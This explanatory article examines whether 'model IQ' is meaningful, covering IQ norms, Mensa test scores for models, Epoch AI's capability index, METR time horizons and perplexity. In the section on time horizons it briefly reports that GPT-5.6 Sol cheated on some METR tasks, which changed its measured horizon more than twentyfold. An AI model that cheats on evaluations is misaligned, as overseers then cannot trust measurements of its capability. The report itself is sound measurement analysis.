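# Is a "very high IQ" AI model technically plausible, and how would its capability be measured?

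## What would it mean for an AI model to have a very high IQ?

"Model IQ" is an informal name for how intelligent an artificial intelligence (AI) model is, by analogy with a person's intelligence quotient (IQ). The models are large language models, neural networks that learn from enormous amounts of text and code and can answer questions, write software or operate a computer. For years people gave these models IQ tests mostly out of curiosity. OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, brought the analogy into policy in November 2026, when it proposed limits on how smart AI becomes relative to people and described perplexity, a measure of a model's error in predicting text, as "our closest approximation of model IQ". In *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, Constantin (2026) writes that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, two of the company's founders, want AI developers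 to agree on such limits and to put safeguards in place before each step up.

A limit "relative to people" requires a scale that measures people. IQ is the only such scale most readers know, but it has a low ceiling.

### IQ is a rank

An IQ score reports where a person stands among other people of the same age. The publisher of a test first gives it to a sample of the population and records how many people reach each raw score. A later test-taker's raw score then becomes a percentile within that sample, and the percentile becomes a position on a bell curve whose mean is 100 and whose standard deviation, the usual unit of spread, is 15. In symbols, IQ = 100 + 15z, where z is the number of standard deviations above the mean. About two-thirds of people fall between 85 and 115. The bell curve fixes how rare each higher score is:

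| IQ | Standard deviations above the mean | People at or above this score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 115 | 1 | 1 in 6 |
| 130 | 2 | 1 in 44 |
| 145 | 3 | 1 in 740 |
| 160 | 4 | 1 in 32,000 |
| 195 | 6.3 | 1 in 8 billion |
| 200 | 6.7 | 1 in 76 billion |

About eight billion people are alive, so the rarest rank anyone can hold is one in eight billion. That rank is 6.33 standard deviations above the mean, which corresponds to an IQ of 195 (100 + 15 × 6.33). A score of 200 would belong to one person in 76 billion, which is far more people than are alive. An IQ of 300 for a future model therefore cannot be a human rank, though someone who predicts it may mean something else.

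Real tests become unreliable at much lower scores. A publisher who tries a test on 2,000 people can expect about one of them to score above 149, which is too few people to calibrate higher scores. *AI + IQ testing (human vs AI)*, a commentator's collection of IQ test results, puts the limit of reliable scores at about 155, even for extended versions of the Wechsler tests, the most widely used family of IQ tests.

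A person with an IQ of 200 is not twice as intelligent as a person with an IQ of 100, because the mean of 100 is a convention. If psychologists had set the mean at 500 and the standard deviation at 100, the same two people would score 1,167 and 500, a ratio of 2.3. Ratios are meaningful only on a scale with a true zero, such as length or weight, and nobody has defined zero intelligence. (The word "quotient" comes from an older method, which divided a child's mental age by the child's actual age. A five-year-old who performed like an average ten-year-old scored 200, so the score did reflect a doubling, but of age.) Equal differences in IQ may not represent equal differences in ability either. The conversion from percentiles imposes the bell shape, so the steps from 100 to 115 and from 145 to 160 are equal in standard deviations, but nothing in the method shows that they take the same amount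 of extra ability.

### IQ tests given to models

The best-known scores come from TrackingAI, a site that gives models the public test of Mensa Norway, the Norwegian branch of the society for people with high IQs. The test has 35 visual puzzles, each a pattern to complete. According to Bug's *Najpametniji AI modeli 2026* (2026), TrackingAI shows the original images to models that can process images and describes the puzzles in words to the others. If a model refuses to answer, the site may repeat the question up to ten times, and it scores the latest answer.

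In April 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro and xAI's Grok-4.20 Expert Mode tied for first place with an IQ score of 145, GPT-5.4 Pro on the image version of the test and Grok on the text version. Ekonomim's *En akıllı yapay zeka hangisi?* printed the full ranking, in which eight models appear twice, once for each version.

| Model | Puzzles in words | Puzzles as images |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 73 | 145 |
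| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 133 | 139 |
| Grok-4.20 Expert Mode | 145 | 133 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 141 | 132 |
| GPT-5.3 | 136 | 109 |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 130 | 82 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 110 | 79 |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 106 | 94 |

GPT-5.4 Pro scored as high as the top person in 740 when it was given the puzzles as images, but in the lowest 4% of people when it was given the same puzzles as verbal descriptions. A psychologist who saw a 72-point gap in one person would first suspect a problem with the test session. There may have been a similar problem here, since the closely related GPT-5.4 Thinking shows a gap of only six points. Claude 4.6 Opus had the opposite gap, scoring 48 points lower with images than with words. Six of the eight models did better with words. One possible reason is that whoever describes a puzzle in words has already picked out the features that matter, which is part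 of solving it.

The scores also change over time. TrackingAI reports rolling averages over recent runs, and CryptoSlate's *GPT-5.4 Pro jumps to 150 IQ on MESNA Norway test* reported a score of 150 for the same model in early April.

A more serious worry is that the Mensa Norway test is public, so its questions and discussions of the answers may well be in the models' training data. TrackingAI therefore keeps a second set of questions that it has never published. ETtoday's *AI智商天花板再刷新！GPT-5.6離線測試IQ達136 比99%人類還高* (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 scored 136 on that set in July 2026, and that several versions of the model, including the one that works from images, got the same score. Claude Fable 5 followed with 130. According to 凤凰网's *GPT-5.6智商首破130天才线！比99%人类聪明* (2026), no model had passed 130 on the unpublished set before, although scores on the public test had already gone above 140.

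Scores on the two sets can differ widely. CryptoSlate's *OpenAI’s o3 scores 136 on Mensa Norway test* reported that in April 2025 OpenAI's older GPT-4o scored 95 on the public test and 64 on the unpublished one. CryptoSlate's later article calls the unpublished set harder, but difficulty alone should not produce a 31-point gap. Norms are meant to adjust for difficulty, since the comparison group also gets fewer answers right on a harder test. Either GPT-4o had already been exposed to the public questions, or the two sets do not share a properly calibrated scale. GPT-5.6's score of 136 is better evidence than GPT-5.4 Pro's 145 because memorised answers are a less likely explanation, but it still measures only performance on pattern puzzles.

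A wider attempt appeared in May 2026 under the name AI IQ. VentureBeat's *AI IQ is here* describes how Ryan Shea, an engineer and investor, estimated IQs for more than 50 models without giving them an IQ test at all. He took twelve existing benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems for AI, and sorted them into abstract, mathematical, programming and academic reasoning. A curve for each benchmark converts a model's result into an implied IQ, and the final figure is the plain average of the four groups:

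IQ = ¼ (IQ_abstract + IQ_math + IQ_programming + IQ_academic)

The method sets a low ceiling on benchmarks that are easy or whose answers may have leaked, so they cannot raise a model's estimated IQ much. Missing results lower the estimate. On this scale, GPT-4 Turbo scored about 75 in October 2023 and GPT-5.5 scored about 136 in May 2026.

The weak point is the curves, which Shea calibrated by hand. No representative sample of people has taken these twelve benchmarks, several of which consist of research-level mathematics or doctoral-level science, so the curves can't represent human percentiles. The sixty points of progress in thirty months therefore depend partly on where Shea drew the curves as well as on the models; steeper curves would have turned the same results into ninety points. One critic quoted by VentureBeat complained that the site never fully discloses how Shea created and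 validated the curves, and VentureBeat notes that he has not published the raw data or the exact conversions as open datasets. *AI benchmarking site maps LLMs on a human IQ scale* reports that Shea's own site calls human IQ a metaphor.

AI models have scored 136 on three different scales. OpenAI's o3 did so on the public Mensa test in April 2025, as did GPT-5.3 a year later. GPT-5.5 scored 136 on Shea's scale in May 2026, and GPT-5.6 scored 136 on TrackingAI's unpublished questions in July 2026. Nobody has shown that any two of these scales measure the same quantity.

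### Why human norms do not carry over

In people an IQ score is informative well beyond the test. People who do well on one kind of mental task tend to do well on others, so a psychologist who knows how someone handles puzzles and vocabulary can make a fair guess about abilities that the test never touched. That guess depends on a pattern of correlations among humans. (Whether models show a pattern of their own is the question behind capability indexes, which combine many benchmarks into one score.)

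*Uneven Evolution of Cognition Across Generations of Generative AI Models* (Galatzer-Levy, McDuff and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that the human pattern fails for models. The researchers adapted the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale for six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and had trained clinical psychologists score the answers. The models scored at or above the 98th percentile on verbal comprehension and working memory, and several reached the test's maximum of 150 for working memory. On perceptual reasoning, which covers visual puzzles and missing parts of pictures, every model but Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored below the first percentile. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 145 on verbal comprehension and 81 on perceptual reasoning, so an average of the two would not describe its ability in either.

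Visual weakness has shrunk since these 2024 models, which could not have scored 145 on image puzzles, but the unevenness has persisted. Galatzer-Levy and colleagues later built a harder battery of 428 items and gave it to newer models, up to Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4. The odds of a correct answer rose more than fiftyfold between Gemini 1.5 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Yet while Gemini models nearly mastered a set of algebra problems presented in words, they improved much more slowly on the same kind of problem in pictures, and more slowly still at spotting what is missing from an image.

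A human vocabulary test works because rare words are harder than common ones, so the point at which a person starts to fail marks that person's level. The researchers wrote 184 vocabulary questions for the new battery, weighted towards rare words, but the models found the rare words about as easy as the common ones. Without an order of difficulty, the questions could not be used to establish a model's level. Memory tests have a related problem. The human versions stop at lists of eight or nine items, so the new battery extends the lists to 1,600 items to find where models begin to fail.

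*Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review of work that applies psychological tests to language models, warns of "shortcut learning", in which a model answers correctly by exploiting statistical regularities in the questions, without the abstract reasoning the test was meant to measure. Choosing norms is also awkward, because Wechsler scores depend on the test-taker's age group and AI systems have no age. *The Cognitive Capabilities of Generative AI* (2024), an earlier Wechsler study, still had to report age-normed scores for the systems it tested.

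High scores also don't guarantee that a model will answer easy questions reliably. In November 2026, Google DeepMind released Humanity's First Exam, a test that repeats simple everyday questions to see whether a model answers correctly every time. According to Techkoll's *Ingen av 18 AI-modeller svarade rätt varje gång i nytt Deepmind-test* (2026), which relies on other outlets' reports, the best models solved nearly every type of task at least once, but none of the 18 models answered correctly every time. People make mistakes too, so the result would be more informative alongside a human error rate on the same repeated questions.

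Test scores can still be used, but only to compare models that took the same test under the same procedure. Galatzer-Levy and colleagues accept this limit and scale their new battery against the performance of other models rather than the human population.

### From base model to working system

It also matters what kind of system takes the test. A language model reads and writes tokens, units of text that are often a word or part of a word. Its developer first trains it to predict the next token across a very large body of text and code. This stage is called pretraining, and it produces a base model. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), says in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that most other techniques in the field only harness the intelligence that pretraining produces.

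A base model continues text, which makes it an awkward assistant. Post-training then shapes how the model uses what it has learned. Much of this stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training process strengthens whatever led to good results. Models trained this way commonly write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. A longer chain of thought often improves the answer, but it uses more inference compute, the computation used to run a model rather than train it.

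A model runs inside a harness, the software that manages its memory, gives it tools such as a web browser or a program for running code, and calls it repeatedly until a task is finished. The harness can have a large effect on the score. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar games that a system must work out without instructions. Buntz reported in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter* (2026) that the same model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, scored 62.7% with the benchmark's standard harness and 99.9% with an OpenAI adapter that preserves the model's hidden reasoning between calls. Anyone converting the result into an IQ would first have to decide whether the test-taker was the model or the model together with its adapter.

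### Four ways to become more capable

If this year's best AI system can prove a theorem that last year's could not, the improvement may have any of several causes. The new model may have higher intelligence per query, meaning that it reasons better when it answers a single request with the same token budget and no tools. Or it may reason no better but have gained a tool, such as a program that checks each step of a proof and reports errors. It may have gained persistence, the ability to keep making progress on one task over many steps or attempts, and found the proof after three days of dead ends. Or its owner may have run ten thousand copies at once, or one copy at many times the speed, and kept the attempt that worked.

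All four routes end in the same proof, so readers can't tell from a headline which one produced it. But the routes have different implications for how well the system will do on the next problem. A proof-checking tool doesn't help with tasks that have no checker. Running ten thousand copies helps most when a correct answer is easy to recognise. Better reasoning per query should improve results on nearly every task.

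AI models usually improve in several ways at once, and developers do not always separate the gains. In its announcement *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI reports that the model completes tasks on Mind2Web, a test of web use, 1.9 times faster than the previous product, and credits both a more efficient model and an updated harness. This speedup does not show whether the model reasons any better.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom drew a similar division in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), where he defines superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. A speed superintelligence does everything a human mind can do, but much faster; at ten thousand times human speed, on his estimate, it could write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. A collective superintelligence consists of many lesser minds organised so that together they are far more capable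 than any existing mind. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter, in the way that humans are smarter than chimpanzees. Bostrom thought that any of the three could in time develop the technology to build the other two. He also thought that quantity is a poor substitute for quality on some problems, just as an office full of hack writers is a poor substitute for one great novelist.

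Bostrom's quality form corresponds to intelligence per query, and his other two forms correspond to speed and copies. Tools and persistence don't clearly fit his scheme, which classifies minds and includes little about equipment or working habits. IQ tests leave them out too. A person takes the test alone, without a computer, in an hour or two, and Newsbomb's *Η «σκληρή αλήθεια» για το τι πραγματικά μετράει το τεστ IQ* lists motivation and persistence among the traits a standard IQ score does not directly capture. So if "very high IQ" has a natural reading for models, it is very high intelligence per query.

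### A working meaning of "far more capable"

Since no human rank exists above 195, a useful definition has to compare results directly. Here, a model counts as far more capable if it does better than the best human experts at hard intellectual work when both have the same budget and tools. Hard intellectual work means tasks on which good specialists often fail, such as research mathematics, engineering design or the analysis of a scientific puzzle. Fast arithmetic does not qualify, because pocket calculators already do it better than people. The tools must be the same so that the advantage of a better harness is not mistaken for greater ability in the model itself.

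The equal budget is the hardest part to define. A fast model can do far more work in an hour than a person can, and a cheap model can make thousands of attempts for one expert's daily fee. Comparing by time and comparing by money are both legitimate, but they answer different questions, so anyone who reports a result has to say which was used. To isolate quality in Bostrom's sense, the fairest arrangement is probably to give the expert so much time that more would hardly help, and to limit the model to a modest number of tokens and a single attempt.

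When OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in late November 2026, its researcher Noam Brown wrote that the model "surpasses top human intelligence in some domains". *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, a post by the blogger thezvi, agrees that the model has very high intelligence but says it has "very low wisdom", meaning that it solves extremely hard problems but has extreme difficulty working out what the user wanted. An IQ test would not measure that weakness, because every question spells out the task. Expert work seldom does, so an expert has to identify the right problem as well as solve it.

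## Can the ability of different models be put on one scale?

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman explained the correlations between people's scores on different mental tests by a hidden quantity he called the general factor, or g. Factor analysis, which grew out of his work, uses these correlations to calculate how much of the variation in test-takers' scores one hidden quantity could account for. In people it is usually a little under half. Human norms don't fit AI models, but models could have a general factor of their own, and a single scale could then rank them without reference to people.

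### A general factor in models

Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. Two studies from 2023 found this pattern but differed on how many underlying factors explain it. Both are dated, since the models they covered are far behind today's. David Ilić, in *Unveiling the General Intelligence Factor in Language Models*, analysed 1,232 models from one public leaderboard and 88 from another, and found a single factor that accounted for 85% of the variance, a measure of how much scores differ. Ryan Burnell and colleagues, in *Revealing the Structure of Language Model Capabilities*, analysed 29 models on 27 tasks and concluded that three factors fit better: reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling. Ilić's sample is much larger, but many models on such leaderboards are retrained copies of the same few base models, so it contains far fewer than 1,232 independent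 models.

In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), from Google DeepMind and Epoch AI, an organisation that tracks AI progress, fitted a single ability score to each model and compared the benchmark results it implied with the real ones. The scores accounted for an average of 71% of the variation on benchmarks with more than 25 results, and 81% on those with more than 40. These figures are probably slightly too high, because the researchers checked the fit against the same results they used to produce it.

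The errors follow a pattern. On SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than its ability score implied and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which uses images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. Ho and colleagues report that Greg Burnham of Epoch AI had already analysed much the same data in 2025 and found that two components explain most of the variance. One is general capability, and the other, which he called "Claudiness", is a combination of strong programming with weak vision and mathematics that is common among Claude models.

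A strong general factor means less in models than it would in people. Suppose someone measured height, vocabulary and running speed in children aged four to fourteen. Factor analysis would find a strong general factor, because older children are ahead on all three. Among ten-year-olds alone, most of it would disappear. Datasets of AI models cover several years of rapid progress, and newer models have usually had more computation and better training for nearly every task, so part of their general factor probably reflects release date. One number can therefore separate a 2023 model from a 2026 model very well and still be a poor guide to which of two current models is better at a given job.

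### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A single scale also solves the problem of comparing old models with new ones. Most benchmarks saturate within a few years, and some within months, which means the best models score too high for the test to separate them. Older models score near zero on the newest benchmarks, so an old model and a new one may have no informative test in common.

Schools face the same problem when students sit different exams, and item response theory is their usual solution. It estimates the ability of the test-takers and the difficulty of the questions together, from the same results. Epoch AI applies the method to whole benchmarks instead of single questions, with this equation:

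score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α is the benchmark's steepness, and σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0% and 100%. A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. If α is 1, a model two units above the benchmark's difficulty scores 1/(1 + e^(−2)), or 88%, and a model one unit below it scores 1/(1 + e), or 27%.

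The same equation can be used to infer abilities from scores, which puts models that were never tested on the same benchmark on one scale. In an imaginary example with three models and two benchmarks, both benchmarks have a steepness of 1, and the difficulty of the easy one is set at zero.

| Model | Score on the easy benchmark | Score on the hard benchmark | Ability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| P | 50% | not tested | 0 |
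| Q | 88% | 27% | 2 |
| R | not tested | 88% | 5 |

Model Q scores 88% on the easy benchmark, so its ability is 2. It scores 27% on the hard benchmark, so that benchmark is one unit above Q, at 3. Model R scores 88% on the hard benchmark, which puts R two units above it, at 5. R is therefore five units ahead of P, although the two have no benchmark in common. This comparison depends on Q, the only model that took both benchmarks.

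Real results are noisy, so no set of values fits them exactly, and a computer looks for the values that come closest. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the 6,802 scores in a complete table. They think their method probably overestimates how hard the hardest benchmarks are, because few models do well on them and so nearly all the data on them come from the flat bottom of the curve.

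Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes the current version, which estimates a range of plausible values for each model instead of a single best fit. This version includes a model only if at least four of its scores, after adjustment to a common scale, are between 10% and 90%, because scores near the extremes reveal little about the model's ability. Epoch AI's *Overview* gives the number of benchmarks as 41.

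Benchmarks vary a great deal in steepness. Epoch AI compares WeirdML, which has a steepness of 0.08, with ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles with a steepness of 0.21. Both have a difficulty of 145.4, but a model's ability must rise by about 35 points to take its score from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, and by only about 13 points on ARC-AGI. A steep benchmark separates models of similar ability sharply, then saturates quickly.

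The equation doesn't determine the scale's zero or the size of its unit. Adding 100 to every ability and every difficulty changes no predicted score, because only the difference between them matters. Doubling all of them while halving every α changes no predicted score either. Epoch AI chose to set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. In the original paper, GPT-5 had a score of 2.65. The numbers now look like IQs, but no person has taken the tests that produce them, so a score of 160 doesn't mean that one person in 32,000 would score that high, as an IQ of 160 does.

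Epoch AI published the following values for models released up to the summer of 2026. The ranges are 90% intervals, and the two anchors have no range because their values are set by convention.

| Model | Released | Index | 90% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 120.8–130.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130 | anchor |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 140.9–143.7 |
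| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | anchor |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 150.0 | 148.0–152.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 155.0 | 153.3–156.6 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | March 2026 | 158.6 | 156.1–161.2 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 | 159.0–164.9 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3–165.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 161.1 | 158.7–164.4 |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 161.6 | 158.9–164.7 |

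The last four models in the table are within 1.5 points of each other, and their intervals are about six points wide, so we can't tell from these data which of the four is the most capable. The gap between each of them and GPT-5 is reliable.

Epoch AI's *FAQ* warns that highly specialised models may score low even if they are very capable in their own domain. Developers can also train towards particular benchmarks, which inflates the index for their models. Epoch AI sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, do this more aggressively, so the true gap between open and closed models may be wider than the index shows.

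### Time horizons

Index points have no everyday meaning. Hours do, and METR, a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do, uses them as its unit. It collects tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and computer security, and measures how long skilled people take to finish each one. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task that it would complete half the time. The equation is:

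P(success) = σ(α(log h − log t))

Here t is the time a skilled person needs for the task and h is the model's horizon. This is Epoch AI's equation again, with log h as the ability and log t as the difficulty. If α is 1, the odds of success are h divided by t. A model with a four-hour horizon would then have four-to-one odds of success on a one-hour task, which means it would succeed 80% of the time. On sixteen-hour tasks it would succeed 20% of the time.

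Epoch AI infers difficulty from how models perform, whereas METR measures it by timing people on the tasks. METR's scale therefore has a true zero and meaningful ratios, so an eight-hour task is twice as long as a four-hour task.

The two scales largely agree. Ho and colleagues found that their ability score accounts for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of METR's horizons. In their fit, each extra unit of ability multiplies the horizon by e^3.69, or about 40, so the 1.05-unit gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5 corresponds to a horizon about 48 times as long. This agreement is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence than agreement between two unrelated tests would be, because both scales draw heavily on programming and reasoning tasks.

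The estimates depend on which tasks METR uses. When METR (2026) added tasks and moved to new testing software, it re-estimated 14 models, and most of the new values fell within the earlier margins of error. Estimates for the most capable models are harder to make because they depend on long tasks, and METR has few of those. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeds at 98% of tasks that take a person under four minutes and 94% of those that take between sixteen minutes and about an hour, so its results on them indicate little about the limit of its ability. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* treats any measurement above 16 hours as unreliable with the current tasks.

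Near that ceiling, better results can lower a model's estimated horizon. Changing all of Opus 4.6's failures on short tasks to passes reduces its estimate by about a quarter. This happens because one curve has to fit both short and long tasks. Removing the short-task failures makes the best-fitting curve steeper, so it crosses 50% at a shorter task length.

For GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest uncertainty came from deciding what counts as a success. METR gave three values for the model's horizon, 11.3 hours, 71 hours and more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored attempts in which the model cheated. The highest is more than 23 times the lowest, and two of the three are far above the 16-hour ceiling. A reader who sees only one of these numbers could conclude that the model can do a long day's work or more than a month and a half of full-time work.

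### Order without distance

A scale can rank models correctly and still misrepresent the distances between them. The house numbers on a street are in order, but number 40 may be right beside number 38 or across a park from it. Judging whether progress is speeding up, or how far ahead of people a model is, requires accurate distances.

The size of the improvement from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, released less than three months apart, depends heavily on the unit. Their 50% horizons are 293 and 719 minutes. If we take horizon length literally as a measure of capability, Opus 4.6 added 426 minutes, more than the 293 added by all earlier progress in AI. On the index, the same step is 5 points, about a fifth of the distance from GPT-4 to Opus 4.5. On the 80% horizon, the length of task that a model completes four times out of five, the step is about 40% as large as all earlier progress.

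Taking logarithms removes the absurdity, because the two scales then describe the step in much the same way. The increase from 293 to 719 minutes is 1.3 doublings, and 5 points on the index corresponded to roughly one doubling when Epoch AI launched it. But using logarithms is a judgement about what capability means, and the data do not require it.

There is some reason to make that choice, because the time people need seems to grow exponentially as a task gets harder for them. A child who hasn't memorised the multiplication tables might need a minute for a sum that an adult does in a second, and the same adult might need weeks for an exam question that a doctoral student in mathematics finishes in an hour. Few people would say that the adult is sixty times better at mathematics than the child, or that the student is hundreds of times better than the adult. METR saw a similar spread among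 professionals. On tasks taken from its own code, its engineers were about ten times as fast as the people it had recruited to measure how long the tasks take humans. A "two-hour task" therefore takes two hours for a particular kind of person, and timing different people would shift the model's horizon.

Epoch AI's index doesn't express ability in hours, but it has a similar problem because the distances between models depend on the shape of the curve relating ability to score. Suppose three models score 27%, 50% and 88% on one benchmark. Under the logistic curve, the gap in ability between the middle and best models is twice the gap between the worst and middle models. With a straight line, it would be 1.6 times as large. With a Cauchy curve, which is also S-shaped but approaches 0% and 100% more slowly, it would be 2.9 times as large. All three put the models in the same order, and statisticians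 choose the logistic curve mostly by convention.

With many overlapping benchmarks, a different curve would change the fine detail more than the broad trend. The harder problem is that people design benchmarks to separate the models of the day. If real progress slowed while each new benchmark covered a narrower range of ability than the last, scores on new benchmarks would keep rising as fast as before, and progress could look steady. Progress would also look steady if it sped up while new benchmarks covered wider and wider ranges.

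In principle, the equation can distinguish these cases because it estimates the steepness of every benchmark, but this requires assuming that all benchmarks follow the same curve, apart from shifting and stretching. A rise from 27% to 50% then represents the same gain in ability as a rise from 73% to 88% on any benchmark, whether it tests programming or geography. If each benchmark can have a differently shaped rising curve, the results determine only the order of the models. The apparent acceleration since 2024 coincided with the arrival of new, steeper reasoning benchmarks, so part of it could come from the tests.

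Some psychometricians accept only the strictest form of item response theory, the Rasch model. Every question in it has the same steepness, so one unit of ability multiplies the odds of a correct answer by the same factor on every question, which gives the unit a definite meaning. Epoch AI's index lacks that property, since one point multiplies the odds by 1.08 on WeirdML and by 1.23 on ARC-AGI. Even in the Rasch model, the steps are equal only in their effect on the odds of answering test questions correctly. A student who gets six out of ten on a mathematics test has 2.25 times the odds of one who gets four out of ten, but that doesn't mean the first is 2.25 times as good at mathematics.

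Epoch AI maintains that the index is linear, so in theory a jump from 100 to 110 should be as "impressive" as one from 140 to 150. It adds that other things people care about, such as the time horizon, need not change linearly with the index. On this view, absolute values and absolute slopes mean nothing, but a change in the slope indicates that progress has sped up or slowed down.

The second half of this position is sensible, and it rules out any claim that ten more points mean a fixed amount of extra economic value or danger. The first half is an assumption. The steps are equal if the logistic curve is right for every benchmark, but nobody has an independent measure of ability to check that against. Physicists once had a similar problem with thermometers. Neither mercury nor alcohol expands perfectly evenly as it warms, so temperature scales based on the two liquids disagree. Physicists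 needed a theory of heat before they could define a temperature scale that didn't depend on the liquid.

### Definitions from theory

A few researchers have tried to supply the missing theory by defining intelligence before measuring it. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, in *Universal Intelligence* (2007), define it as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and turn that into a formula:

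Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

The agent is π, and each μ is an environment, anything from a coin-guessing game to a simulated city. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward there, on a scale from 0 to 1. K(μ) measures the environment's complexity as the length in bits of the shortest program that generates it. The formula adds up the agent's expected rewards over every environment a computer could generate, giving more weight to simpler ones. An environment with a ten-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a twenty-bit program has a weight of about one millionth.

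Υ has a true zero, covers every goal that a reward can express, and makes no reference to people. If anyone could calculate it, statements such as "twice as intelligent" would have a meaning. But mathematicians have proved that no program can compute K for every environment, and the sum has infinitely many terms. The result also depends on the programming language used to measure the length of a program. Changing the language changes which environments count as simple, which can reverse the ranking of two agents.

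François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI puzzles, objected in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) to measuring performance alone. A developer can obtain almost any level of skill at a fixed task by supplying enough built-in knowledge or enough practice, so skill by itself reveals little about intelligence. He defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. In simplified form:

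intelligence ≈ average over tasks of (skill reached × difficulty of generalising) / (prior knowledge + experience)

"Difficulty of generalising" is how far the task differs from what the system has seen. By this definition, a person who plays decent chess after twenty games is more intelligent than a program that reaches the same level after twenty million games.

The two definitions can rate the same model very differently. Legg and Hutter's formula gives a frontier model full credit for whatever rewards it can collect using what it learned from an enormous quantity of text. Chollet's formula puts that learning in the denominator, so a model that reached the same skill with a thousandth of the text would score far higher. People need something closer to the first definition to judge what a model could do next week, and something closer to the second to judge how it would cope with a truly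 new problem. Chollet's measure is hard to apply because there is no agreed way to put a number on a model's prior knowledge. ARC-AGI works around this by using unfamiliar puzzles that require little prior knowledge.

### Strange intelligence

Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, argue that it is a mistake to look for a single quantity. Like Legg and Hutter, they think of general intelligence as the ability to use information to achieve many goals in many environments. They accept that this ability comes in degrees, but a single score requires someone to sort countless possible goals and environments into types and decide how much each type counts. One reasonable scheme might give a system an intelligence of 3.56, while another equally reasonable one gives a very different number. Legg and Hutter's formula has the same problem, since its weights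 depend on the choice of programming language. Human abilities aren't a neutral standard either, because people find language easy and abstract logic hard, and a different species would design a different test.

The two philosophers expect AI to have "strange intelligence", which mixes superhuman and subhuman abilities in a way no person does. Even within one subject, a system may combine remarkable insight with mistakes that few people would make.

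Ho and colleagues acknowledge that splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight in Epoch AI's index, even though no AI model had changed. They also state that no single number can fully describe what AI systems can do. Fitting the same kind of statistical model with four axes and adding human results gives a more informative but less tidy comparison with people. It places the best systems of mid-2026 above every human group on scientific knowledge and reasoning, and about level with skilled generalists on long computer tasks. On fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, they have probably passed the average person but remain behind experts. The human positions are tentative because repeated runs of the fit do not all give the same ones.

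Although the weights are arbitrary, they don't always affect the ranking. If one model beats another on every kind of task, it ranks higher under any weights. This is nearly the case for models several years apart, so no sensible weighting would put GPT-4 above Claude Fable 5. The weights matter when each of two models is better at something, as with the Claude and Gemini models on programming and images. They matter most in comparisons with people, whose strengths are very different from those of models. So one scale can order models across generations fairly well, but it can't give a unique answer to how far a model is above or below a human.

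Chilson and Schwitzgebel conclude that an obvious blunder does not show that an AI system lacks outstanding general intelligence, just as people's inability to navigate by echo, as bats do, does not show that people are stupid. Models' failures on the everyday questions in Humanity's First Exam are real weaknesses that matter to anyone who relies on these models, but they do not determine where a model falls on a single scale of ability.

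## Does prediction error show how intelligent a model is?

A capability index depends on the benchmarks that people happen to write, and those benchmarks saturate. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, which OpenAI published on 22 November 2026, Pachocki proposes a measure that needs no test questions. The developer shows a base model text it has never seen and measures its error in predicting each next token. OpenAI has used this prediction error for years as its main measure of progress in pretraining, and the post gives results for 13 models. Pachocki wants developers to use prediction error to compare their models and to agree on when to stop making them more capable.

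### How log-perplexity works

To predict the next token, a language model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Log-perplexity depends only on the probability it assigned to the token that actually came next. Suppose a base model reads a program containing the line "return total / count", which its tokeniser, the software that cuts text into tokens, splits into four.

| Next token | Probability the model assigned to it | Surprise |
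| --- | --- | --- |
| return | 50% | 0.69 |
| total | 25% | 1.39 |
| / | 80% | 0.22 |
| count | 10% | 2.30 |

The surprise at a token is the negative natural logarithm of its probability. It is zero if the model was certain of the right token, and it grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. Log-perplexity, also called cross-entropy loss, is the average surprise over all N tokens of the test text:

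log-perplexity = −(1/N) Σ ln p(token | all earlier tokens)

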